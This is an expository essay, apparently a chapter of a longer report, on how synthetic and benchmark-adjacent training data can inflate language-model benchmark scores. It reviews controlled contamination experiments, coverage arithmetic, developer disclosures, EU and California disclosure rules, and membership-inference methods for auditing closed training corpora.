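When a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning, each task comes with an environment, the software the agent can act on, such as a code repository or a simulated shop. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments and 37 datasets for reinforcement learning, covering competition mathematics, programming, science and a suite of reasoning puzzles.

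The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers often build environments by adding tools and a scoring program to existing problems. Any benchmark items among those problems become part of the new environments. For its terminal tasks, NVIDIA took seed instructions from several public datasets, including SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. SWE-bench has training and test splits, and the report's list of seeds doesn't show which one NVIDIA used.

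Building environments is also cheap. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) puts the cost of generating long terminal tasks at about $1.08 per accepted task, not counting evaluation. The tasks were hard, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the 105, typically after dozens of steps.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small model, on simulated interactions raised its score on the airline part of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, from 16.0 to 47.7, compared with 36.3 for GPT-4. In the notation of the previous section, the gain could come from higher coverage (c), better reasoning on unfamiliar problems (b), or both.

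### Choosing data by benchmark score

Coverage can increase even when nobody designs a dataset to resemble a benchmark, because developers use benchmarks to decide which data to keep. The Olmo team considered 25 sources of math data, ran 80 short training trials, and chose five that did well on MATH and GSM8K. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-corpus models from a university in Abu Dhabi, the developers chose the proportions of their pretraining data by predicting the benchmark scores each mix would produce at full scale.

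Such trials are a sensible way to find good data, but a dataset that happens to contain many semantic duplicates of test items will also do well, and the developer will keep it for that reason. The Olmo team removed text that matched any split of its benchmarks, including the training splits, but such filters miss most duplicates that are worded differently (see the first section).

### How much synthetic data developers report

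The table collects figures that developers have published. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus generated entirely from a fixed set of sources, mostly 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The Olmo figure is for midtraining, a stage after pretraining that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. It is the total for the datasets that the team labels as synthetic.

| Report | Synthetic data | What it was for |
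|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | About 10 trillion tokens | Pretraining, with a corpus of 22 trillion tokens |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 2.83 trillion tokens | Translations for release; NVIDIA trained Super on a small part |
| *It's All Training* | Almost 80 billion tokens | The whole of training |
| *Olmo 3* | 57.5 billion of 100 billion tokens | Midtraining |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | About 55,000 of 85,000 prompts | Reinforcement learning for agents |

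These figures aren't directly comparable, since a trillion tokens of rephrased web pages may improve reasoning benchmark scores less than a billion tokens of worked competition problems. But they show that the "millions of tasks" in *ARC-AGI-3* would be a modest amount by current standards. At 5,000 tokens of reasoning per puzzle, a million puzzles would come to 5 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the synthetic text in K2-Horizon's corpus.

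Other developers reveal less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of its pretraining corpus, over 32 trillion tokens, but its section on data doesn't state how much of the corpus is synthetic. It says that DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated text out of its web data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) concludes from the reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other models that synthetic data forms the core of reinforcement learning for agents. It adds that the developers have released neither the datasets nor detailed descriptions of how they made them. "Core" is a fair description for DeepSeek-V3.2, although about a third of the prompts came from existing sources such as GitHub.

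The table has no figures for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the models that matter most to the dispute. According to *It's All Training*, many leading labs have built internal synthetic datasets with the best available models, and none of these datasets are public. Tramel goes further and says that developers build frontier models through synthetic pretraining, though the evidence in his lecture comes largely from open models and published research. Sutskever has also said that companies build training environments with evaluations in mind. These statements make it very likely that the closed labs use these methods on a large scale, but they don't show how much of the labs' data resembles any particular benchmark.

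### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a benchmark draws on N kinds of problem and that a generator is equally likely to produce any of them. One generated problem misses a given kind with probability 1 − 1/N. If the problems are independent, all m of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^m, which is very close to e^(−m/N) when N is large. The expected coverage is therefore

```
coverage ≈ 1 − e^(−m/N)
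```

For N = 100,000, this gives 63% coverage after 100,000 problems, 95% after 300,000 and over 99.99% after a million, which leaves about five kinds uncovered on average. If each puzzle cost as much as the terminal tasks above, a million would cost about $1.1 million, though short grid puzzles are probably cheaper. An organization that trains frontier models can easily afford that.

The formula assumes that one example of each kind is enough. If the model needs ten, a million problems cover only 54% of the kinds, because each kind gets ten examples on average and nearly half get fewer. Two million problems would cover 99.5%. Needing more examples of each kind increases the number of problems required, but not by enough to make coverage impractical.

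The value of N matters much more, and 100,000 is only an illustration. Nobody has counted the kinds of puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, and the count depends on how finely one divides them. If each distinct combination of rules is its own kind, there could be a billion kinds, and a million samples would cover 0.1% of them. If a kind is a broad idea such as "complete the symmetric pattern", there may be only a few thousand.

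The idea in *ARC-AGI-3* that models can adapt over a certain distance suggests a way to sort puzzles into kinds when measuring coverage. Two puzzles are of the same kind if a model that has practiced on one can adapt to the other. A better reasoner can adapt over a greater distance, so there are fewer kinds for it to cover and it needs less practice. The same million synthetic puzzles might cover most of a benchmark for a strong model but very little of it for a weak one, so a high score achieved through coverage would still depend partly on reasoning.

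### Why real generators cover less

A real generator samples unevenly and tends to produce what is common in its own training data, so a model asked for grid puzzles may write many reflections and color swaps but few puzzles with an unusual rule. When SYNTH's developers prompted a single large model for ordinary questions, its phrasings and formats collapsed into a narrow range even though the instructions varied. They instead fine-tuned a smaller model to follow explicit constraints, which they drew at random along six dimensions, including question type, complexity and the kind of user asking.

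Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 kinds are common and the generator picks one of them 90% of the time. The other 90,000 kinds share the remaining 10%. For the last column of the table, suppose also that half of the generated problems repeat earlier ones.

| Problems generated | Even generator | Skewed generator | Skewed, half repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | 19% | 15% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 36% | 24% |
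| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 70% | 48% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

After a million problems, the skewed generator has produced about 90 examples of each common kind but has missed a third of the rare kinds. Making ten times as many problems covers almost all the rare kinds. The skew would matter less on a benchmark dominated by common kinds, but ARC-AGI's designers try to make every task distinct, so rare kinds probably make up much of the test.

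Generating more problems doesn't cover kinds that the generator never produces. If it can't produce 20,000 of the 100,000 kinds, coverage stops at 80% no matter how long it runs. Seeds set a similar limit, since the 750,000 problems that the Olmo team generated from MATH cluster around 7,500 originals, and an idea missing from all of them may not appear. The SYNTH models show this limit in their comparatively bad results on benchmarks that reward broad web knowledge, which their makers attribute to the limited set of sources.

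Repeating the loop can make the narrowing worse. When models train on the output of earlier models for several generations, rare cases tend to disappear and the output becomes more uniform, which is called model collapse. Developers can counter it by keeping human-made data in the mix, varying the instructions, and discarding near-duplicates. A loop that starts from the thousand public ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles can reuse those originals in every round.

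The first premise is therefore plausible for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-2, which has a fixed format, a public training set and answers that a program can check. It is much less plausible for open-ended work such as judging a legal strategy, where nobody can list the kinds of problem or easily check the answers.

### Synthetic data can also build transferable skill

Experiments can test whether synthetic data also makes models better at other things. In the broadest controlled study of synthetic pretraining data, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures. They measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models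 trained on web text alone.

Practice for a particular test doesn't easily explain better prediction of unseen text, so the rephrased data must have taught the model something more widely useful. But Kang and colleagues also found that training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and that training on textbook-style text alone led to notably higher loss in many domains. The benefit depends on the kind of synthetic data and on what the developer mixes it with. Loss is also only an indirect measure of reasoning.

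The SYNTH experiment compared three models of 600 million parameters on actual tasks. The models differed only in their training data, which was SYNTH for one, English Wikipedia for another and educational PDF documents for the third. The researchers gave the Wikipedia and PDF models some extra training so that they could handle the answer format. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

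This result seems more favorable to purely synthetic data than Kang and colleagues' findings, perhaps because SYNTH mixes many kinds of task instead of using a single textbook style. The lead extended over 30 benchmarks, and the corpus came mainly from encyclopedia articles, so close imitation of individual tests probably doesn't explain most of it. Still, SYNTH includes multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems, and these are very small models. The SYNTH model answered only about 42% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Retraining it without the written reasoning hardly changed that figure but lowered open-ended accuracy from 24.3% to 22.0%. The reasoning text seems to have helped a little, mostly with truthfulness and questions in specialized fields.

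Tramel describes an experiment that bears more directly on reasoning. Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, 20% of which were reasoning data in mathematics, science and code. After pretraining, it scored 49.9% on coding, against 40.9% for a baseline. After reinforcement learning, the gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems, where the model scored 32.4% against 13.2%. The early reasoning data apparently gave the model something that later training could build on, which stored answers alone would not obviously do. But the reasoning data included code, so the experiment shows transfer to other programming problems, not to an unrelated field.

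DeepSeek tested whether training on synthetic agent tasks transfers to other tasks. It applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned version of its model, using only synthetic tasks like trip planning, and the model improved on outside tool-use benchmarks. DeepSeek also reports that the environments and tools in the tool-use benchmarks it tested did not appear in the final model's reinforcement learning. Scores on those benchmarks can't come from practice with the same tools, but the benchmarks still resemble the training tasks in general form, since in both a model calls functions, reads the results and decides what to do next.

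Some synthetic data therefore improves performance beyond the problems it resembles, at least on related tasks, so the third premise, that the gains do not carry over, is false as a general claim. It could still be true of data made to resemble one benchmark, although results from the two Olmo math datasets suggest that this varies too. One helped equally on two benchmarks, and the other helped mainly on the one that had guided its design.

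## Controlled experiments: does training on near-copies of a test transfer?

The two Olmo math datasets came from trial runs meant to pick good training data, so they give only weak evidence of how far training on test-like problems transfers. A controlled experiment can give stronger evidence. Researchers train one version of a model with near-copies of some test items and another without them, then score both on those test items, on other items from the same benchmark, and on a related benchmark. If premise 2 of the coverage argument is right, the version trained with near-copies should score higher than the other version on the benchmark's other items. If premise 3 is right, it should score no higher on the related benchmark.

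### Near-copies in Olmo 3's training data

Before running an experiment of this kind, Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common near-copies are in real training data. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data for semantic duplicates of benchmark items, using an embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar content get similar lists. For each item in MBPP and Codeforces, they took 100 candidates from the 0.1% most similar texts in each of five training datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify each candidate as a duplicate or not, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs Flash had labeled duplicates.

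Every MBPP item and 76% of the Codeforces items had at least one semantic duplicate. The team found none for the short murder mysteries it used from the MuSR benchmark.

The researchers call the MBPP and Codeforces figures lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. In a hand-labeled sample, it missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. But false positives could inflate the figures, because each test item has up to 500 candidate matches and is counted if the judge accepts even one. This is a minor concern for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates and the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in the hand-labeled sample. For Codeforces, the team confirmed 1,150 pairs out of as many as 234,000 candidates, so a judge that wrongly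 accepted one pair in 200 could have produced that many by mistake. The recheck by Gemini 3 Pro makes this less likely, but the Codeforces figure is still less reliable than the MBPP figure.

Many of the matches are also rather distant. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. A programmer who can solve the training item can solve the MBPP item by counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. But the training item is a well-known textbook exercise, and seeing the connection takes some thought. A model trained on many such matches has learned the methods it needs for the test, which is a less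 serious problem than having seen the answers.

Published string filters miss almost all of these duplicates. The most effective one, OpenAI's 50-character search, removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs but only 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, all the filters the team tried removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. Olmo's developers had already filtered the corpus, which probably removed some of the duplicates that are easier to catch, so the same filters might do somewhat better on raw text.

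### Fine-tuning on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, the team split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on duplicates they had generated from one half. A MuSR mystery starts from a tree of facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, so the team could write a new story around the same tree, or change branches that don't affect who did it. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, reordered them, or swapped whole categories, such as shapes for colors. For MBPP, they had a model write different Python solutions to the same exercises and kept the ones that passed the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out the reasoning for Olmo to imitate.

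The table gives accuracy in percent. "Seen" items had duplicates in the fine-tuning data. The control benchmarks are TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (another set of programming exercises) for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
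| | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates, reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Semantic duplicates, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

MuSR supports premise 2 most clearly. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points, and just as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones, so the model can't have gained much by recognizing particular mysteries. It apparently learned how to solve mysteries of this type, partly by learning to reason like Opus. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, accuracy reached only about 82%.

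The team did not fine-tune on new murder mysteries that duplicate no test item. If those had worked equally well, the gain would have come from practice with the genre, not from duplication. The team did try the corpus texts closest to MuSR, which hardly changed accuracy (65.3% with one set, 68.6% with another), and concluded that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gain. But they had found nothing like a MuSR problem in the corpus, so even the closest texts gave the model no practice with murder mysteries. The missing comparison doesn't weaken the coverage argument, because if new mysteries do work, a developer can raise scores by generating look-alikes without duplicating any test item.

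The MuSR control provides much less evidence about premise 3. Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective before any fine-tuning, and random guessing gets about 24%. A model that starts this close to chance is unlikely to show a modest improvement on the test.

The ZebraLogic results gave premise 2 little support. Training on reworded puzzles barely changed accuracy on the unseen half of the test, and combining all three changes lowered it by 8.5 points. The team tentatively suggests that the combined changes made the training puzzles and their accompanying reasoning too different from the test. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half by 6.5 points, but Olmo may have already seen some of those puzzles, because its earlier training included about half the test. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control. It consists of school science questions (it is unrelated to ARC-AGI), so its flat score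 is almost no evidence of whether practice on logic puzzles helps with other logic problems.

Olmo's training allows an unplanned comparison between stages with and without known copies of the test. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in a stage that trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, where the researchers found no duplicates of the test. It then rose to 32.9%, less than half the earlier gain, in the reinforcement learning stage, whose data contained the exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the first gain to better logical reasoning in general.

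In the MBPP experiment, the gain from fine-tuning on semantic duplicates carried over to other problems. Accuracy rose by 7.2 points on unseen MBPP items and by 11.7 points on HumanEval, contrary to premise 3. These are small tests, and if the runs are treated as independent, the HumanEval gain is a little over two standard errors and the MBPP gain about one and a half. Fine-tuning on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on seen items but only 2.4 on unseen ones, and lowered it by 6 points on HumanEval. One possible reason for the difference is that the semantic duplicates were good programming lessons, since each showed a new way to solve an exercise and had a comment explaining every line.

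### A smaller dose mixed into ordinary data

Developers don't normally fine-tune a model on duplicates of a single benchmark, so the team also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From their search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR because Olmo's data contained no duplicates of it, so the experiment would include only those they added. In the clean condition, they fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In the other two conditions, they replaced 500 of these with either four semantic duplicates or four exact copies of each of 125 mysteries. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

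| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Olmo result is the least reliable, because the clean and contaminated runs did not differ after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are more reliable. When trained on exact copies, both Qwen models answered at least 99% of the seen mysteries correctly and also improved on the unseen ones. Evidently a model can memorize its training items and still learn something from them that helps with similar items.

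The experiment's rate of duplicates is more realistic for some benchmarks than for others. The rate comes from MBPP, whose short exercises are common in any large collection of code. Duplicates of Codeforces problems were much rarer, with only a few confirmed per problem. The experiment also duplicated 125 items at once, so one type of puzzle made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. However, Olmo's pretraining text contains relatively few deliberate rephrasings, and companies that rephrase text on a large scale may have more duplicates.

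Even here, premise 3 did not hold perfectly. The Qwen3 model that trained on duplicates also improved modestly on TrueDetective.

### Mixing copies of a test into pretraining

Training on exact copies helped the Qwen models with other mysteries, but a pretraining experiment found only recitation. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached the ceiling with the most copies.

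The researchers then made two new versions of the test, one with only the wording of the problems changed and one with only the numbers changed. Accuracy was close to 0% on both, however many copies the model had trained on.

This is strong evidence that the models had memorized text. It is weaker evidence about what copies would teach a capable model, because the models that had seen no copies also scored about 0% on competition mathematics. A model that small may only be able to memorize a worked solution, not learn from it in other ways. The Qwen models in the MuSR experiment had over 20 times as many parameters and could already solve some of the mysteries.

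Memorized solutions were also fragile. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score of a model trained on 1,000 copies of the test by a factor of 40, since one stray token can spoil the rest of a long recitation. Longer pretraining on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made models that had seen few or no copies of the test better at predicting its solutions, but it made heavily contaminated models worse, perhaps because they forgot what they had memorized.

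Scores jumped only when the training data included many copies of the test. For the largest model, 100 copies came to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of its training data. A frontier model's training data probably wouldn't include that much of one test by accident. But in these experiments, a given number of copies helped larger models more, so far fewer might be enough to raise a frontier model's score.

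### Practice problems that avoid the test

Unlike these copies, benchmark-adjacent problems contain no test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only for cases where test items enter the training data, and "benchmaxxing" for optimizing toward a benchmark without seeing its test set. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared the two in controlled training runs at several model sizes.

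The Inflation Score measures how much the extra training data widens the gap between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and its accuracy on a held-out set that requires the same capability. The baseline is the gap for a model that didn't get the data. Suppose a model scores 60% on the benchmark and 58% on the held-out set without the extra data, and 80% and 63% with it. The gap grows from 2 points to 17, so, as a simple difference, 15 of the 20 points gained on the benchmark are inflation, while the other 5 also appear on the held-out set.

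Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data that closely resembles a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test set itself. So even a filter that removed every test item from the training data would not make a score trustworthy.

They also built Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. The baker's rolls problem, for example, would still need a multiplication and a subtraction but would have a different story. Models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, and the researchers infer that the models had learned shortcuts specific to GSM8K. This result supports premise 3 more strongly than the MuSR experiment does, because the skill failed to carry over even to the same calculations in a new setting. However, an unfamiliar setting can make problems harder for any model,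 so only a larger drop than in models trained without the extra data counts as evidence of shortcuts.

To detect such data, the team compared gradients, the changes that a training example would make to a model's weights. If a synthetic problem and a test item would change the weights in nearly the same way, training on the problem probably helps the model answer the test item, even if the two are worded differently. This method worked better than comparing embeddings but was still imperfect.

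An audit of 46 open-weight models found patterns similar to those in the controlled runs, which makes it more plausible that benchmaxxing happens in practice. But finished models differ in size, training data and much else, so an audit can't isolate the effect of look-alike data the way a controlled run can.

Many of the paper's authors work at DatologyAI, which curates training data for other developers. They include Ari Morcos, its co-founder and chief executive, who presented the company's synthetic pretraining data, BeyondWeb, in *Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. DatologyAI benefits if developers worry about badly made synthetic data, but it also has a reason not to discredit synthetic data or benchmarks altogether, because it advertises BeyondWeb by its average score on 14 benchmarks.

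A separate group, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), obtained a similar result in *Benchmark Shadows*, which kept the training settings fixed and varied only the data. Benchmark-aligned data raised narrow scores but limited the model's broader development, while more varied data led to better generalization. The more varied data also spread weight changes more widely across the network.

### Giving every model the same practice before comparing them

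If training on near-copies of a test can raise a score this much, it is unfair to compare two models that had different amounts of it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt suggested giving all models the same large amount of training on the task before comparing them, a remedy they first proposed in 2024.

They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark during training, such as adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data or choosing a data mix by its benchmark scores. They regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, not as cheating. But it makes a model that has practiced the task look better than one that hasn't, even if both would learn it equally well.

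The researchers tested 56 base models with up to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. With equal pretraining computation, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

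They also ran the experiment in reverse. Fine-tuning only some of the older models on the task data gave those models a lead over the rest of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the lead the newer models had held. The lead disappeared when all of the older models were fine-tuned on that data.

Another experiment separated practice with a format from memory of particular questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no advantage over older ones under the usual scoring method, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. The questions were the same in both cases, so memorizing them can't explain the difference, but familiarity with the multiple-choice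 format probably can.

These results strongly suggest that most of the newer models' lead at equal computation came from practice. They are weaker evidence about general reasoning. In the notation of the second section, equal practice removes differences in coverage, c, but heavy practice also pushes c toward 1 for every model. The score then depends almost entirely on a, the accuracy on covered problems, and very little on b, the accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Two models with the same score after 600,000 practice problems could still differ greatly on new kinds of problems. The comparison also covers only models that predate the widespread use of long reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning.

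### Does reinforcement learning reach beyond its training problems?

Reinforcement learning might teach something more general than fine-tuning, since the model has to generate its own solutions. Public benchmarks are poorly suited to testing this because the base model's training data may already include them. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* describes a study in which gains on a familiar math benchmark did not appear on newly made problems. Some researchers have therefore built artificial problems so they can control all the relevant training data.

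In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations. Their main measure, pass@128, counts a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts gets both the steps and the answer right. It indicates whether the model can solve a problem at all, even if it rarely does.

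On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but left pass@128 unchanged, so the model only became more reliable at problems it could already solve. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only some of the time, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The improvement extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in the model's training and on which the base model had scored close to zero. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adds new abilities when the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. The model has nothing to learn from problems that are too easy, and it solves problems that are too hard so rarely that it gets no signal from them.

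Transferring a skill to a new setting was harder. The team kept the underlying calculations and changed the story, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Half of the reinforcement learning problems used the new setting, but they didn't help when pretraining had included almost none of it. When two-operation examples in the new setting made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could build on them to reach problems of up to 20 operations. Most everyday settings probably pass that threshold for a model trained on much of the web, though a deliberately unfamiliar game might not.

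In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), Pang and Wang describe a model that learned a good method but stopped using it on harder problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B an output and the code of a function that changes one string of digits into another, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. For example, if the function doubles each digit and keeps only the last digit of each result, the output 66 could come from 33, 38, 83 or 88. The model can derive the options for each digit from the code, or guess whole strings and check them one by one.

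Pang and Wang trained the model on 18 functions and tested it on 6 others. On test problems of the same length and form as the training problems, it got about 90% right and usually derived its answers. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model had to find more solutions, but fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. On the three hardest kinds of test problem, the model derived its answers less than half the time, and most failures came from listing guesses until it ran out of room.

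Training transferred very well to new functions of the same type and very badly to a somewhat different type, which is close to what premises 2 and 3 predict. But Pang and Wang largely restored the better method by replacing half the training problems with ones that have only a single solution, such as undoing a function that adds 3 to each digit. These look less like the harder test problems, which ask for several answers, and they are not clearly more difficult than the problems they replaced. Yet they nearly doubled how often the model derived its answers on the harder tests and greatly improved its accuracy there, probably because working backward from the code has a clearer advantage over guessing when there is only one solution to find.

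*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that transfer also depends on the type of reasoning. Abductive reasoning, or inferring an explanation from observations, generalized poorly to problems that reinforcement learning had not covered, and in some cases got worse on them.

For premise 3, these studies suggest that the variety of the training data matters as much as its quantity. A model trained on a million puzzles that can all be solved with the same trick may learn little else. Training on a mix of problems that share an underlying method can improve results even on problems unlike any in the mix.

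### How far results from small models apply to frontier models

Spiesberger, Schaeffer, Zhang, Pang and their coauthors trained models with between 34 million and 9 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and train on far more text. The experiments are good evidence that training on data resembling a test can raise scores on unseen items while leaving related abilities unchanged, and greater scale does not obviously rule that out. It is much harder to infer from these experiments how large the effect would be in frontier models.

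Training on near-copies of test questions raises the score less for a model that already reasons well, like Model B in the second section, so experiments on small models may lead us to overestimate how much of a frontier model's score comes from coverage. On the other hand, the same synthetic data would cover more of a test for a stronger model.

In most of these experiments, models also trained briefly on one narrow type of problem. Frontier developers mix many environments and subjects, and Pang and Wang's results suggest that such mixing helps transfer. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their search did not cover the synthetic data that leading developers supply through reinforcement learning environments. In the split-half experiments, they fine-tuned with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Full training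 could produce larger or smaller effects.

Only a company with a frontier model could repeat the experiment at full scale, by training the model once with near-copies of the test and once without them.

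## What outsiders can find out about a closed training corpus

Premise 4, that the leading closed models made their gains through coverage, would be much easier to check with access to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues could search for near-copies in Olmo 3's data because its developers had published it. For closed models, outsiders have only what the companies disclose and any traces of the data that appear in the models' answers.

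Most detection methods check whether the training data contained the test items themselves, and can't directly test whether it contained synthetic problems that resemble them. A developer that generated a million look-alikes for training but removed every test item could pass all of these checks.

### What developers disclose

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model. These reports deal mostly with safety and say little about training data. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 described the data in general terms, as public internet text, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers had provided or generated. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro listed synthetic data among the model's data sources but didn't give an amount or a purpose.

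Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave more detail about decontamination. The company removed documents that contained exact copies of test questions and answers, used approximate matching for longer items, and filtered out documents with canary strings, which are unique runs of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Anthropic still cautioned that the model's AIME score might be inflated, because the model sometimes gave correct answers that didn't follow from its reasoning.

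None of these descriptions would reveal benchmark-adjacent data. A new competition problem in the style of AIME carries no canary string and matches no test item, so Anthropic's filters would leave it in, as they are meant to. Developers can disclose this kind of data if they want to, as NVIDIA did in its report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which describes the company's "benchmark-oriented" data and how much each group of scores changed.

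Companies have been disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Scores that year ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

### What the EU and California require

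Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary has fields for the main types of source, the names of large public datasets, the most heavily crawled web domains and the AI models used to generate any synthetic data.

The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it is less suited to studying benchmarks. A reader might learn that a developer used a particular model to generate text, but not that the model started from the training split of a science exam. The 7,500 MATH problems that the Olmo team used as seeds would probably be too small a dataset for the developer to have to name. Regulators can request more detailed documentation, including how the developer selected its data, but the public can't see it.

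California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. Developers have to list the datasets' sources or owners, give the number of data points in general ranges, and describe any cleaning or modification. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, and may explain why. Frontier developers will almost always answer yes, so this disclosure doesn't change the case for premise 4.

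### Low loss and other statistical traces

If a developer doesn't disclose its training corpus, outsiders have to work from the model itself. Membership inference is a family of statistical tests for whether a given text was in the training data. Training on a text makes it more predictable to the model, so the tester records the probability the model gives each token and compares these probabilities with those for texts the model can't have seen. If the model predicts the baker problem from the first section far better than similar problems written last week, it may have trained on the baker problem.

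In practice the signal is weak. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several such tests on models with public training data, so they could check the answers. Most of the tests barely did better than guessing, partly because a large model is typically trained on each text only once or a few times, and partly because texts inside and outside the corpus overlap so much that the boundary between them is fuzzy. The tests are even less likely to detect a semantic duplicate, because training on the melon version of the baker problem makes the calculation more familiar but hardly makes the words "trays" and "rolls" more predictable.

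Testing a whole benchmark at once gives a stronger signal, because small differences add up over many items. In 2023, the developers of the Chinese model Skywork compared a model's loss (prediction error) across GSM8K's test problems with its loss on new problems GPT-4 had written in the same style. A much lower loss on the real test suggests that the model trained on it.

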